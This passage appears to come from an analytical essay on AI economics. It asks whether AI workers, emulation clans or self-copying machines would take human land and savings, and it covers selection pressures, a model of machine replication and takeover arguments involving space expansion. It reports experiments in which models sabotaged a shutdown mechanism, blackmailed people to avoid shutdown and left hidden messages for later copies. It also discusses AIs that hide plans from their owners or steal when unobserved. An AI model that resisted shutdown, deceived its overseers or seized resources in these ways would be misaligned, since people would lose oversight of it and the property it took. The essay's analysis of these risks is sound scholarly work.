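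The group can be smaller still. *Gordon Tullock's Theory of Dictatorship and Revolution* (Apolte 2015) reports Tullock's view that dictators have little to fear from the public and much to fear from their own officials, who can hope for high positions in the next government. Most violent changes of government are therefore coups. For rich humans, the equivalent officials would be the AIs that guard their land, keep their accounts and judge their disputes. Twenty-five guards who took all the rent would have 100 sacks each. If a coup had a one-in-ten chance of success, paying each guard a bit over 10 sacks would make loyalty worth more than the gamble and cost the landowners about a tenth of their rent. This is much cheaper than buying off the majority, but only a few AIs would benefit, and the landowners would need to know which ones were able to betray them.

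Large uprisings do sometimes happen, and Apolte explains them with threshold models, in which each person joins once enough others seem to have joined. If people's thresholds range evenly from nobody to everybody, one bold person can set off the rest in turn. Copies of one mind would tend to have the same threshold. If each of 500 copies would join once 50 others had, none would go first, and all would look loyal. But if a fault or a hacker made 50 of them rebel, the other 450 would follow at once. Years of calm would therefore be weaker evidence of future calm in a workforce of copies than in a human one.

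### Clans that act as one

Tullock's paradox assumes that each rebel weighs its own risk against its own tiny effect on the outcome, which members of a clan might not do. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) argues that evolutionary pressures would favour groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group. Shulman's 2010 talk *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* extends the argument to any intelligent program that can substitute for human workers, and compares such groups with social insects. *Superorganism* (Alex_Altair and Kaj_Sotala 2012) summarises the main advantage as the ease with which people can duplicate uploads and preserve the ones with useful traits. A copy that dies for its clan loses its recent experiences, but the clan can start another copy from the saved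 original.

If each extra rebel still raises the chance of success by 1 in 2,500, a clan of 500 raises it by 20 percentage points. All 500 members would gain a sack a year if the rebellion succeeded, so joining is worth an expected 100 sacks a year to the clan. The clan would join even if it expected to lose a tenth of its members. More generally, a clan gains by joining when each member's risk of death is smaller than the clan's share of the AI population. That limit falls from one in five with five equal clans to one in a thousand with 1,000, where each clan has much the same reason to stay out of the rebellion as an individual does.

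Coordination could also help humans. Shulman thinks superorganisms could pose greater risks of overriding human values, but could also make global coordination problems easier to solve. Clans could agree to leave human land alone and punish any clan that broke the agreement, since a clan that seized all the land would threaten the other clans as well as the humans.

The law could also rely on clan members to police each other. Hanson suggested making all copies of a mind responsible for what any of them did, with fines where possible, and letting clans insure themselves against the cost. Lenders could refuse credit to an upload if any member of its clan had deliberately defaulted. A clan with savings would then watch its own members more closely than a human police force could. These penalties would do little to deter a clan living at subsistence, which could not pay a fine, unless it needed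 to borrow for its next hardware.

### Taking the land through taxes

An AI majority with votes could take from rich humans by taxing land, without a revolt. Economists have often favoured land taxes because they can't reduce the amount of land, and the nineteenth-century American writer Henry George wanted governments to take nearly all of the rent from land. A government could impose such a tax on humans and AIs alike and describe it as a sensible reform.

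In the valley, a landowner who lets a field to copies receives 100 sacks and needs 10, so he could survive a tax of up to 90 percent of the rent. Someone who farms the field by hand grows 20 sacks and can spare 10. Since the tax depends on what the field would fetch if copies farmed it, a rate of just over 10 percent would leave him short of food. Farming by hand protects people from falling wages only if nobody taxes the land at its market value. Someone living in a city flat would face the same problem if the flat could hold a few hundred servers.

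Human owners could offset a land tax by holding other assets. A family with shares in the whole economy could pay the tax out of dividends, and might hardly notice it if the shares grew faster than the tax. But a majority that wanted the money could tax dividends next, and many households own a home and very little else.

AIs might also leave human property alone because any group of them could become the next target. Hanson wrote that short people could kill all the tall people tonight, but then blond people might be next, and nobody knows where it would end. If power among AIs shifts unpredictably, each group may likewise prefer a rule that protects everybody's property. The argument is weaker for a land tax than for open theft, because a tax on rent sets a precedent for taxing landowners, and an AI that lives on its wage would have nothing to fear from that. Much therefore depends on how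 many AIs own land, as it does for Hanson's comparison of humans with retirees.

### Where the seized rent goes

Suppose the copies take the land and divide all 2,500 sacks of rent equally. Each then has 2 sacks a year and needs 1, so each can support another copy. The population grows until the whole harvest just covers upkeep, at 10,000 copies. They produce 10,000 sacks and live on 1 sack each, as the original 2,500 copies did.

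How long the copies stay better off depends on how fast they multiply. A human population that grew by 2 percent a year would take about 70 years to quadruple, so human rebels could enjoy the land for the rest of their lives. If the copies double every month, they quadruple in two months and the gain is gone. In that time, each original copy receives extra income worth about four weeks of upkeep, a poor reward for a dangerous revolt. But two months feel like 167 years to a mind that runs 1,000 times faster than a human's, so fast copies might still find the revolt worthwhile.

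Population growth would also cancel the copies' gains from any concessions by the landowners. If the humans gave the copies 1,000 sacks a year, shared equally, the number of copies would rise to about 4,265 and each copy's income would fall back to 1 sack. The extra copies would also raise the rent from 2,500 to about 3,265 sacks, so the landowners would be only about 235 sacks worse off after making the payment. Humans could therefore be generous at little net loss, but this would not bring lasting peace with copies who wanted a better standard of living, because the payment would not permanently raise their income.

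If the law held the number of copies at 2,500, however, a successful seizure would permanently give each of them 2 sacks a year. Such a limit could protect human wages, but it would also make human land more valuable to the AIs already there.

Some AIs might accept being poor. Hanson thought that uploads who copied themselves until they reached subsistence would have chosen to, much as parents give up wealth and leisure to have children. A mind that values the number of its copies could go from 2,500 copies to 10,000 by seizing the rent, and that gain would not fade. Feeding the 25 humans at subsistence would leave room for about 500 fewer copies. Minds of this kind would also multiply faster than others. The Malthusian limit therefore removes the reason for seizure mainly for AIs that want to live well.

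### Whether low pay is a grievance

Meltzer and Richard assume that everybody always wants to consume more, but an AI might not. If a copy needs 1 sack to run and wants nothing else for itself, doubling its income does not improve its life, so it has no reason to vote for a tax on human land. It would appear extremely poor in the statistics even though it had everything it wanted.

An AI that wants little for itself may still want many resources. A charity worker who lives modestly may want a government to spend billions on her cause. Similarly, an AI trained to prove theorems or protect forests might want all the land and energy it could get for that purpose, and would want them just as much if its wage were ten times higher. Better pay would not protect human landowners from such an AI unless the money let it pursue its aims.

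Poverty is a weak predictor of revolt among humans too. Apolte finds no consistent link between a population's deprivation and its likelihood of overthrowing its government, because deprivation doesn't solve the problem of who goes first. Beliefs may matter more. Acemoglu and Robinson describe how revolutionary leaders persuade followers that taking part is worthwhile in itself, so that some will accept the risk even if they gain nothing. Leaders have to persuade human recruits one by one, but whoever controls the training of AI workers can make millions of copies loyal or disloyal in one step.

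Hanson expected resentment to come mostly from separation. He observed that violence is rare between groups that live mixed together and more common between neighbouring nations, between ethnic minorities and governments, and between slaves and owners. He therefore wanted uploads to live and work among ordinary people and to lend and sell through the same institutions. He also advised against taxing them especially heavily or treating them as property.

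This conflicts with Hanson's own suggestion for humans who lose their wages. If voters demanded help, he preferred taxing uploads to banning them, though he admitted that such a tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich if each copy were counted separately. Firms already treat their AI workers as property. Hanson thought the same warning applied to any AI "capable of wanting to revolt", but an AI trained not to want that would give its owners no such reason to change.

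## Which attitudes to property survive among competing AI workers

AI workers as a group could come to respect human property less even if no individual worker changed its mind. Suppose one in a hundred of the valley's copies cheats its landlord whenever nobody is looking. If the extra income lets each cheat leave 10 percent more copies per generation than an honest worker, more than half of all copies will be cheats after 50 generations. If cheats instead lose customers and leave 10 percent fewer copies, only about one copy in 19,000 will be a cheat after the same period. The outcome depends on who decides which minds to copy and which behavior they reward.

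### What selection needs

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich list the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, offspring resemble their parents, and some kinds leave more offspring than others. None of these conditions requires genes, so software can meet them.

AI workers differ because companies train different models and customers give them different instructions. Boudry and Friederich think it is unclear whether most future variation will come from copying errors or from designers' deliberate changes. Most variation now comes from designers, since people decide which systems to develop and release.

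Inheritance is almost perfect when a company runs another copy of the same model, and less exact between a model and its successor. Companies also borrow ideas from rivals, so a trait can spread between AI families that have no common ancestor. Boudry and Friederich argue that this borrowing weakens selection because it tangles the lines of descent.

The third condition holds because companies run many copies of a popular model and retire unpopular ones. But a disposition affects the population only if later copies inherit it. A worker may come to resent its landlord during a long shift, but later copies won't inherit that resentment if they start from the original model file.

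### Minds that buyers choose

Buyers mostly want AI workers that are cheap, capable and obedient. Such choices would produce Caplan's robot-like ems, copied from what he called on Econlib "humble workaholics with minimal personal life". A reader of his review added that ems so easy to copy and delete could never form their own culture, so they would lack the separate identity that Caplan feared in more humanlike ems. Hanson replied that controlling ems "isn't always so easy", and asked how much control stockholders have over public firms.

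Dog breeding shows that buyers can get obedience if they select for it. Boudry and Friederich point out that many breeds are meek because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. But breeders have also produced fighting dogs, and an army that copied its most lethal AI would be domesticating it too, so domestication does not guarantee safety.

Buyers want an AI to respect their property but may care much less about their neighbours'. Suppose a farming company can choose between two AI managers. The first never touches the neighbour's well, and the second draws water from it whenever it can, taking 1,000 dollars' worth a year. If the neighbour has a 3 percent chance each year of proving the theft and winning 20,000 dollars, the expected cost is 600 dollars, and the company does better with the second manager. If the chance rises to 10 percent, the expected cost is 2,000 dollars,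 and the company does better with the first. Buyers therefore favour AIs that respect other people's property only as far as courts make buyers pay for violations, unless the buyers have scruples.

Buyers can also select only on what they see, so they can't tell an honest AI from one that steals only when nobody is checking. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI that hides selfish motives must already be selfish, so the argument assumes the selfishness it is meant to explain. They add that the deception would count as evolution only if it built up over many generations without designers noticing and selecting against it.

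This reply answers the evolutionary argument, but an AI could hide a plan for reasons other than selfishness. Many writers on AI risk rely on "instrumental convergence", the idea that staying switched on and gaining resources help with almost any goal. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's short version, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." An AI told to keep a factory supplied might hide its plan to divert a neighbour's electricity because its owner would stop it. This disposition could arise without selection, and selection by buyers would not remove it while it stayed hidden.

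### Minds that copy themselves

Hanson's contract lawyer decides for herself whether to make copies. When minds like her control their own copying, the values that lead to the most copies come to dominate the population, whether or not anyone else likes those values.

Hanson expected lenders to speed this up by looking for capable people with the most extreme and pliable values, who would be the most likely to repay. Investors might even use drugs or torture to change values, comparing the results in copies that started out identical. He did not advocate this, and suspected that ordinary human values vary enough to make it unnecessary.

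Hanson predicted that selection would favour whatever brought a clan the highest long-term financial return, rather than the greatest eagerness to copy. Suppose two clans start with equal wealth. One reinvests carefully and grows by 20 percent a year. The other spends its savings on having three times as many copies at once, then grows by only 10 percent a year because many of those copies earn too little. The careful clan overtakes it in about 13 years. Minds that copied themselves too little would also lose out, and spending on "frills" that did not raise productivity in proportion would disappear.

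Attitudes to death would change as well. An upload might be offered a venture that could make a lot of money but would probably leave the new copy bankrupt and evicted from its hardware. Many people would refuse, but minds that saw this as losing a few memories, as Hanson's ems do when a spur (a short-lived copy) ends, would accept. Hanson expected their attitude to spread. The threat of deletion would do little to deter such a mind from theft, but a fine on its whole clan would deter it.

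Hanson did not spell out what this implies for other people's property. A clan that has survived by maximising its returns would presumably judge theft by its expected return, like any other investment. Selection would work against gratitude to the humans who built the first AIs if it reduced the clan's returns, but not against honesty towards lenders, because a clan that nobody will lend to cannot buy hardware quickly. As long as many of the lenders are human, selection through credit favours minds that honour at least some human claims.

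The same selection also breeds caution, because it favours minds that take risks roughly by the Kelly rule, which maximises long-run growth. Imagine a clan that could seize human land worth half its wealth, but would lose nine tenths of everything it owned if it failed. If it cared only about its average gain, it would try when the chance of success was above 64 percent, but if it maximised long-run growth, it would want at least 85 percent.

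This caution protects humans less against poor clans. If the land were worth nine times the clan's wealth and failure still cost the clan nine tenths of that wealth, the growth-maximising clan would try to take the land at even odds. Near the Malthusian limit, most clans would have small savings, while a few human estates could be enormous.

### A market that fills up with machines

Selection by buyers can also fail when machines copy themselves, even if buyers keep control of the power supply. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models such a case. The result mentioned earlier, in which AI ends up producing only AI, comes from this model.

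The economy has hardware and a fixed supply of electricity, both owned by people. Each firm runs one machine, which uses up its hardware and produces output that can become either new hardware or goods for people. The firm decides how much electricity the machine gets, and the machine's software decides how to divide the output. It turns the first h units into new machines with the same software and the rest into goods for people. A machine with h = 1 replaces itself and makes goods with everything else.

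Ely and Szentes use a general production formula. The figures below are for a simple case in which a machine that receives e units of electricity produces 4e/(1 + e) units of output and the total electricity supply is 100 units.

| State of the economy | Machines | Electricity per machine | Output per machine | New machines | Goods for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for consumers | 100 | 1 | 2 | 100 | 100 |
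| Machines make only machines | 300 | 1/3 | 1 | 300 | 0 |

Total output is higher in the second row, as it is in Korinek's economy without people. The machines own the land in Korinek's version, but here people still own all the electricity and every firm. The electricity has a price of zero because the firms make only unwanted machines and so have nothing to pay with.

#### When buyers can read the software

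Suppose an error produces a machine with h = 1.2 in the first economy. With a full unit of electricity, it would make 1.2 copies of itself and 0.8 units of goods. If buyers can read its software, they may refuse to pay anything for the copies. The firm would then earn 0.8 and pay 1 for the electricity, so it would leave the machine unplugged.

Ely and Szentes prove that such prices keep the economy stable, but readable software does not guarantee them. If every machine sold for 1 regardless of its software, a firm would earn as much from the faulty machine as from a normal one, and the faulty machines would multiply. Buyers protect the economy by paying less for self-promoting machines, though they could also have accepted them at the normal price.

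If nobody can tell the machines apart, they all sell at the same price and receive the same amount of electricity. The number of machines with h = 1.2 then grows by 20 percent a round, or about a thousandfold in 38 rounds.

#### Why small mutations win

Ely and Szentes think the realistic case lies in between. Buyers see a noisy reading of how many machines the seller's machine made, and can base the price on it. If the error is never larger than a, the reading for a normal machine is always between 1 − a and 1 + a, so a higher reading means the machine is faulty.

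To make things as hard as possible for the faulty machine, suppose that buyers scrap all its offspring whenever a reading exposes it. Its numbers then still grow each round by a factor of at least

h · G(1 + a − h)

where G(x) is the probability that the error is no larger than x. The first term is the number of copies, and the second is the chance of escaping notice.

In the next table the largest possible error is 10 percent, and errors become steadily rarer as they approach that limit.

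| Extra copies per round | Chance of exposure | Change in numbers per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.005% | +0.1% |
| 1% | 0.5% | +0.5% |
| 2% | 2% | about 0 |
| 5% | 12.5% | −8% |

Halving the number of extra copies halves the advantage but quarters the chance of exposure. Some mutation is therefore small enough to win, however precise the readings are. By the main theorem, if there is any opacity at all, the only stable outcome leaves people with nothing to consume.

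That outcome is stable because every machine receives just enough electricity to produce one unit of output, which becomes one copy of the machine. A newcomer can't make more than one copy from one unit of output. A machine that made some goods for people would make less than one copy, and its line would die out.

#### What the theorem depends on

The theorem describes where the economy ends up but not how long it takes. With the readings in the table, the best mutation takes about 2,800 rounds to grow from one machine in a million to half of all machines. If a round lasts a month, that is more than 230 years. Readings ten times as precise would raise this to about 276,000 rounds, because the best mutation would be a hundred times smaller and grow a hundred times more slowly. Near-transparency may not save the economy in the end, but it would leave people a long time to notice the change.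 However, if machines replaced themselves every day, the mutation would take less than eight years with the readings in the table.

The result also depends on how measurement errors are distributed. Ely and Szentes assume that the likelihood of an error varies smoothly, so it must fall to zero at the largest possible error. If every error up to 10 percent were equally likely, a machine making 1 percent extra copies would be exposed 5 percent of the time, and the calculation would no longer show that it spreads. But real measurement errors rarely have such a sharp cutoff, so this is a weak reason for comfort.

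Buyers in the model also treat any reading that a normal machine could produce as if it came from one, and they don't keep records of families. In the example, a buyer who averaged about 70 readings from one family could suspect a 1 percent excess. Smaller excesses would take longer to find but would also spread more slowly.

The most doubtful assumption is that each machine copies its own software onto the hardware it makes, and that people cannot rewrite that software. Today a company usually installs new copies from a stored original, so an error in one copy is not passed on to later copies. The owner of a saved copy of an honest machine could also restart production from it at any time, and in the machine-only economy the electricity for this would be free.

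Stored originals do not help if they already contain the error. Ely and Szentes mention the use of AI to train AI as a present-day example of the loop they describe. If models write the training material for their successors, a small bias towards their own kind could pass from one original to the next.

### Whether this counts as Darwinian evolution

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that natural selection would make advanced AIs selfish. As Boudry and Friederich describe his argument, AI already meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Competition pushes companies and governments to hand decisions to the most effective agents, which tend to be deceptive, power-seeking and weakly constrained by morality. Altruism evolves only in special circumstances, for example among relatives or between partners who can return favours, and neither would apply between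 us and AIs that surpass people at everything. New AI generations can also follow each other far faster than human ones.

Boudry and Friederich accept Lewontin's three conditions but argue that they do not support Hendrycks's conclusion. The conditions hold for sheepdog breeding as well as for evolution in the wild, and selfishness is typical only where selection is blind, meaning that nobody picks the winners with a purpose in mind. Using the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework, in which a process can be more or less Darwinian in several respects, they place AI development far from the typical case. People design new systems such as GPT-5, often in large leaps, and choose which ones to keep.

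Biologists usually consider a species domesticated if humans control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by that standard, since most choose their own mates. An AI that copied itself without human supervision would have "gone feral", and Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that it would be very dangerous for such AIs to compete for computing time and money.

They cite aviation and nuclear power, which both became much safer, as evidence that market competition need not make products more dangerous. Airlines that neglected safety lost customers. Security failures before the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie led to costly settlements that contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

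The aviation example applies poorly to property, because passengers choose airlines with their own lives in mind, while a company that buys an AI does not bear most of the loss if the AI harms a stranger's holdings. Nuclear power is a better comparison, because strict rules protected people who lived near reactors whether or not they bought the electricity. Boudry and Friederich concede that general-purpose AI can go wrong in many more ways than a reactor, which makes such rules harder to write.

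Boudry and Friederich also argue that opacity does not make selection blind, since breeders improved crops and animals for thousands of years without knowing about DNA, even if they sometimes got poisonous potatoes. This is true, but the buyers in Ely and Szentes's model also choose with a purpose and still end up with nothing. The difference is that a breeder decides which potatoes to plant, while a machine in the model loads its own software onto everything it builds. The harmful result therefore requires self-copying as well as opacity, and Boudry and Friederich's case is strong as long as people control the copying.

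The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* reports on a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* about AI systems that can replicate, vary and undergo selection. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes the paper's two scenarios, a "breeder" scenario in which people direct the selection and an "ecosystem" scenario in which AI variants compete and spread with little oversight.

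The paper treats the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards the second. This system keeps an archive of software agents, uses a language model to write a new version of one of them, and tests whether the new version is better. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry rightly objects that its human designers set the coding tests, and therefore the selective pressure. Wanting to survive gives an agent in the archive no advantage unless it helps the agent pass the tests.

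Boudry and Friederich also expect natural selection to matter less as minds become more capable. They argue that AIs far cleverer than people would design their successors deliberately instead of relying on blind trial and error. They overlook selection among the designers. Suppose 100 equally rich AI firms each design their successors deliberately. Ninety of them insist on leaving human land alone, which lowers their monthly growth rate by 1 percentage point. The other ten start with a tenth of the wealth and hold 27 percent after ten years and 55 percent after twenty. The population shifts towards the less scrupulous firms even though none of them evolves blindly. The ninety could prevent this only by agreeing on rules and enforcing them against the ten.

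### What tests of AI agents can show

In some experiments, the number of agents depends on how well they do. Leibo, Perolat and colleagues trained simple game-playing programs this way in *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Programs that share one neural network form a "species", and more members of a species go to any "island" where they earned high scores. In one game, each player is a young clam that can swim or settle. A clam that settles immediately gets a safe but modest reward, and richer feeding grounds lie more than ten steps away. Clams that settle side by side cannot feed, so crowding makes the safe choice worse.

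Ordinary learning programs settled immediately and never found the better ground. Leibo and colleagues report that population pressure drove agents to try strategies they would not otherwise have reached. In this game the clams responded to scarcity by looking elsewhere, but they could not take a neighbour's food, and their total number was fixed. The result shows that crowding can change what agents learn, but not whether they would learn to steal.

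Tests of language models are more relevant to the question, because these models already work as agents. Hadfield and Koh cite 2025 experiments in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a mechanism for switching it off and Anthropic's Claude tended to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down. They also cite a model that other researchers trained to put security holes into code, which then suggested that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin.

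The last experiment shows that traits can come in bundles, so selecting for one may also select for others. A company that trained an agent to find loopholes in its competitors' contracts might get one that also exploited loopholes in the company's own contracts. Unlike dog breeders, who can observe the traits of the animals they choose, a buyer of an AI may not know which other traits came with the skill.

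Such tests show how a model behaves in a particular situation, but not whether it holds a lasting attitude. Language models have learned from many stories about trapped or mistreated characters, so an agent told that it is starving or overworked may continue a familiar story. Hadfield and Koh mention work that disputes whether these models have stable preferences. A model might defend property under one wording of a scenario and seize it under another.

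Even a stable attitude would matter for evolution only if it spread. Researchers could test this by letting AI agents earn money, pay their own running costs and copy themselves, then seeing whether honest or dishonest agents had more descendants. Victims would also have to be able to stop trading with a thief, or the test would reward theft by design.

Notes could pass attitudes from one copy of a model to later copies, independently of the model's file. Hadfield and Koh describe a safety test in which Claude expected to lose its memory and tried to leave hidden messages for later instances of itself. If one copy wrote that the landlord cheats, a later copy that read the note could adopt the grievance. A company could prevent this by deleting the notes, but it would also lose useful experience, so most companies would probably filter the notes instead.

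### What happens to inherited land and savings

Selection among AI workers puts a human heir in a weak position because she usually offers an AI nothing it could not get by taking her land. To survive, respect for her title has to be part of a broader habit that helps AIs compete.

As long as people choose which AIs to copy, selection favors AIs that obey their buyers, because buyers keep those, and AIs that respect other people's claims, because lenders and courts make ignoring those claims expensive. An heir benefits from both habits even if she never buys an AI, provided she can afford to prove her case. Theft would then stay rare because it would be bad for business, as crashes are for airlines. Protection would be weakest against encroachments too small or too well hidden to bring to court.

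Clans that own savings and control their own copying would keep to the rules less reliably. Selection would favour clans that respected human property when others were watching or when a breach would damage their credit, and violated it otherwise. A clan might gain more by keeping the trust of lenders than by seizing a thousand small human estates. But seizing one very large estate, or the property of a whole class of owners whom other AIs would not defend, could be worth the risk.

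AIs that copied themselves without supervision would have the least reason to respect property. They would first take what software can reach, such as computing time and money in online accounts, so people's bank savings would be in danger sooner than their land. This would happen even if no AI wanted the property for itself, because lineages that used whatever they could reach would outnumber those that asked permission.

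In Ely and Szentes's economy, the owners keep their titles to the electricity and no machine takes anything from them, but they lose everything because the titles become worthless. Farmland would hold its value better because its owner could still grow food on it by hand, but shares in a power company might not hold theirs.

The order of events therefore matters a great deal to heirs. If, for long enough, human buyers, lenders and courts decide which AIs succeed, the first AI clans with their own savings will have prospered by following the rules and will stand to lose if those rules collapse. If uncontrolled copying comes first, the early fortunes will go to AIs that never needed anyone's permission.

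## Whether expansion into space relieves the pressure on Earth

AIs might have no reason to take anything from human heirs, because almost all matter and energy lies beyond the Earth. The Sun emits about 2.2 billion times as much power as reaches the Earth. As *On Eating the Sun* points out, it also contains the vast majority of the matter within four light-years and is only eight light-minutes away. Some enthusiasts for rapid AI development conclude that superintelligent AIs would leave the Earth alone, since they could put solar collectors in empty space instead of on farmland.

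If AIs expanded into space, the supply of land and energy would, in Korinek's terms, no longer be fixed. How much this would help depends on how quickly the AI population caught up with the new supply, and on whether AIs went to space before or after using up Earth's resources.

### How long the Sun would last

If AIs already used as much power as the Earth receives from the Sun, and their use doubled whenever the economy did, they would need the Sun's entire output after about 31 doublings. That is 31 months if the economy doubles monthly, as in *The Age of Em*, and about 46 years if it doubles every 18 months, as in Hanson's 2001 model. More efficient machines would delay this, but not by much. If each doubling of the economy raised power use by only half, the Sun's output would be enough for 53 doublings.

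The star nearest the Sun, Proxima Centauri, is 4.25 light-years away. If the AI population doubled every month, it would be using the Sun's entire output while a ship that left on the first day at the speed of light was still more than a year and a half from Proxima.

The speed of light also limits expansion in the long run. After t years, ships can have reached at most a sphere with a radius of t light-years. Its volume is proportional to t³, so it grows each year by a fraction of

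3t² / t³ = 3/t

If settlement spreads outward in a sphere at a constant speed, the volume it can reach grows by 30 percent a year after ten years, 3 percent after a hundred and 0.3 percent after a thousand. A population that grows at a steady rate therefore eventually grows faster than the space it can reach. At 2 percent a year, the population starts to grow faster after about 150 years. Between year 150 and year 1,000, the sphere grows about 300-fold and the population 20 million-fold.

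The last column of the table gives a rough date at which AIs would run out of starlight. The estimate assumes that ships set out at light speed on the first day and that there is one star as bright as the Sun in every 250 cubic light-years, which is generous because most stars are dimmer.

| Doubling time | Sun's output in full use | Population grows faster than reachable space | Every reachable star in full use |
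|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2.6 years | after 4 months | 2.6 years |
| 18 months | 46 years | after 6.5 years | about 65 years |
| 35 years (2% a year) | about 1,090 years | after 150 years | about 2,000 years |

If an AI population doubled every 18 months, thousands of other stars would provide room for less than two more decades of growth. Space would give a slowly growing population much more relief, but that population would also take much longer to put pressure on the Earth.

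### What new land does for wages and rents

The people of the valley might find a second valley with 25 more fields as good as theirs. The table shows what then happens to the 2,500 copies and to the rent on each field.

| Fields | Copies | Wage (sacks) | Rent per field (sacks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2,500 | 1 | 100 |
| 50, before more copies arrive | 2,500 | 1.4 | 71 |
| 50, after more copies arrive | 5,000 | 1 | 100 |
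| 2,500, if the number of copies is fixed | 2,500 | 10 | 10 |

The new fields raise the wage by about 40 percent until the number of copies doubles, which might take a month. Even at the higher wage, a person without land earns far less than the 10 sacks a year they need. Landowners temporarily lose almost a third of their rent.

If a law held the number of copies at 2,500 while the land grew a hundredfold, the wage would rise to 10 sacks, just enough for a human to live on. The old landowners would lose nine tenths of their rent unless they also owned some of the new fields. Expansion into space therefore helps people who work if the number of copies is limited, but otherwise helps only the people who own the space.

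### Why the Earth comes first

Google, SpaceX and other companies have proposed data centres in orbit. In an orbit that stays in sunlight, a solar panel receives about 1,360 watts per square metre, roughly five times the average at a very sunny place on the ground. But the equipment has to survive a rocket launch, and in a vacuum it can shed heat only by radiating it.

The cost of going to orbit would limit what data-centre operators pay for land on Earth, much as Ricardo's poor soil limits the rent on good soil. Suppose solar panels on a hectare of sunny ground produce an average of 500 kilowatts. If the same power costs 100 dollars more per kilowatt each year in orbit, an operator will pay up to 50,000 dollars a year for the hectare, the rent that made food unaffordable in the earlier farmland example. For the rent to fall back to 1,000 dollars, power in orbit would have to cost at most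 2 dollars more per kilowatt each year than power on the ground.

Expansion into orbit could stop rents from rising without limit and still leave them far too high for people who don't own land. Operators would probably use deserts before farmland, which would delay the problem. But as long as operating in space costs noticeably more than operating on the ground, a growing AI population will fill the cheap places on Earth first.

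Communication delays give fast minds another reason to stay on Earth. Hanson wrote in 1994 that these delays would make the Earth feel bigger to a fast upload, and that colonising space would seem "a slower and more forbidding prospect". An em that thinks 1,000 times faster than a human would wait what feels like almost four seconds for a reply from a satellite 550 kilometres overhead, and more than 11 days for one from a station near the Sun. Long calculations that need no conversation could move to space early, but teams that have to talk to each other would want to stay close together on Earth.

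High growth at home also discourages long journeys. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled settlers who compete to expand as fast as possible, and found that they would not leave their home system in earnest until growth there began to slow. He proved this for two cases, one where ships face a constant risk of destruction per unit of distance and one where settlement spreads as a steady wave. In an economy that doubles every month, resources invested at home would grow about two-quadrillion-fold during the 51 months a ship needs to reach Proxima at light speed, if growth could continue that long. Growth at home slows when resources there run short, so the pressure on Earth will have arrived before large numbers of settlers leave for other stars.

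### A gap in the collectors

AIs could harm the Earth from space. Solar collectors between the Earth and the Sun would block sunlight, and a full shell of collectors around the Sun, inside the Earth's orbit, would turn the light into infrared radiation, which keeps a planet warm but which plants cannot use.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that AIs collecting the Sun's energy would not leave a gap in their collectors to let sunlight reach Earth, even though the gap would lose them only 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, yet Arnault will not send a stranger $77 just because he is rich. Similarly, an AI that does not care about humans would have slightly more energy for its own goals if it closed the gap.

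Yudkowsky also rejects the idea that humans could keep their sunlight by trading with AIs. The billionaire Bernard Arnault will not pay 77 dollars for a biscuit that he can buy more cheaply elsewhere. An AI would leave humans the sunlight only if it got more from what they made with it than from using the sunlight itself. European settlers did not leave Native Americans their land in return for trade, because the land was worth more to the settlers than the trade.

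He does not expect every AI to stop after collecting a few gigawatts. If a company's AI escaped and lived harmlessly off one solar panel, the company would count it as a failure and build another. As in selection among AI firms, a few ambitious systems would be enough to fill the sky, even if most collected less.

Readers on the discussion site LessWrong, replying to *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, a copy of the essay, disputed the comparison with Arnault. One pointed out that humans would be asking to keep something they already have, as if a man took over your company, which earned you 77 dollars a year, made it worth billions, and was then asked to keep paying you the 77 dollars. Another noted that Arnault has given around 100 million dollars to charity, about 0.1 percent of his wealth. A third replied that humans would be competing with every other cause an AI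 might favour, as a stranger competes with every charity Arnault could support.

One reader estimated that counting the rest of the universe makes the loss to AIs smaller by a further factor of about 10^20. Another answered that early energy is especially valuable because it lets AIs send out more probes before the expansion of the universe carries distant stars out of reach.

These replies show that an AI would give up little by sparing the Earth, which Yudkowsky accepts. His essay is about AIs that do not care about people at all, and they would not give up even that much. He adds that an AI that wanted to keep people alive could easily do so without a large solar system, since all human bodies together run on about 800 gigawatts, less than a hundred-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The optimists' hope therefore depends on what the AI wants, not on how much room there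 is.

Leaving a gap in the collectors would not be enough to protect the Earth. A LessWrong reader noted that the Earth would receive its usual sunlight through the gap, plus about the same amount of power in infrared from the surrounding collectors. By a rough calculation, doubling the power the Earth absorbs would warm it by nearly 50 degrees Celsius. The AIs would also have to aim their waste heat elsewhere or build a heat shield.

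#### Cheap for all, expensive for one

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considers what would happen to people after misaligned AIs seized power. He thinks keeping humans alive would probably delay the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month and lose them well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Even very weak concern for humans could therefore be enough for the AIs to spare them. He still puts the chance that industrial expansion wipes out humanity after such a takeover at about 15 percent.

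One of his reasons is that several AIs might race each other and fail to coordinate. Suppose two equally large AI groups double every month, and one of them stops for a month to protect the Earth. It ends up half the size of its rival, with a third of the combined total instead of half. If both stop, neither falls behind. A delay that loses only a billionth of the whole can therefore reduce the share of a competitor that stops alone by a sixth of the whole.

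The gap in the collectors has the same problem. Spread over all AIs, its cost would be negligible even for copies at the Malthusian limit. A copy that costs 1,000 dollars a year to run would pay less than a ten-thousandth of a cent a year. But whoever could build in the gap would give up all the income from that spot by leaving it open. The gap would stay open only if AIs or humans had a rule against filling it and someone strong enough to enforce the rule.

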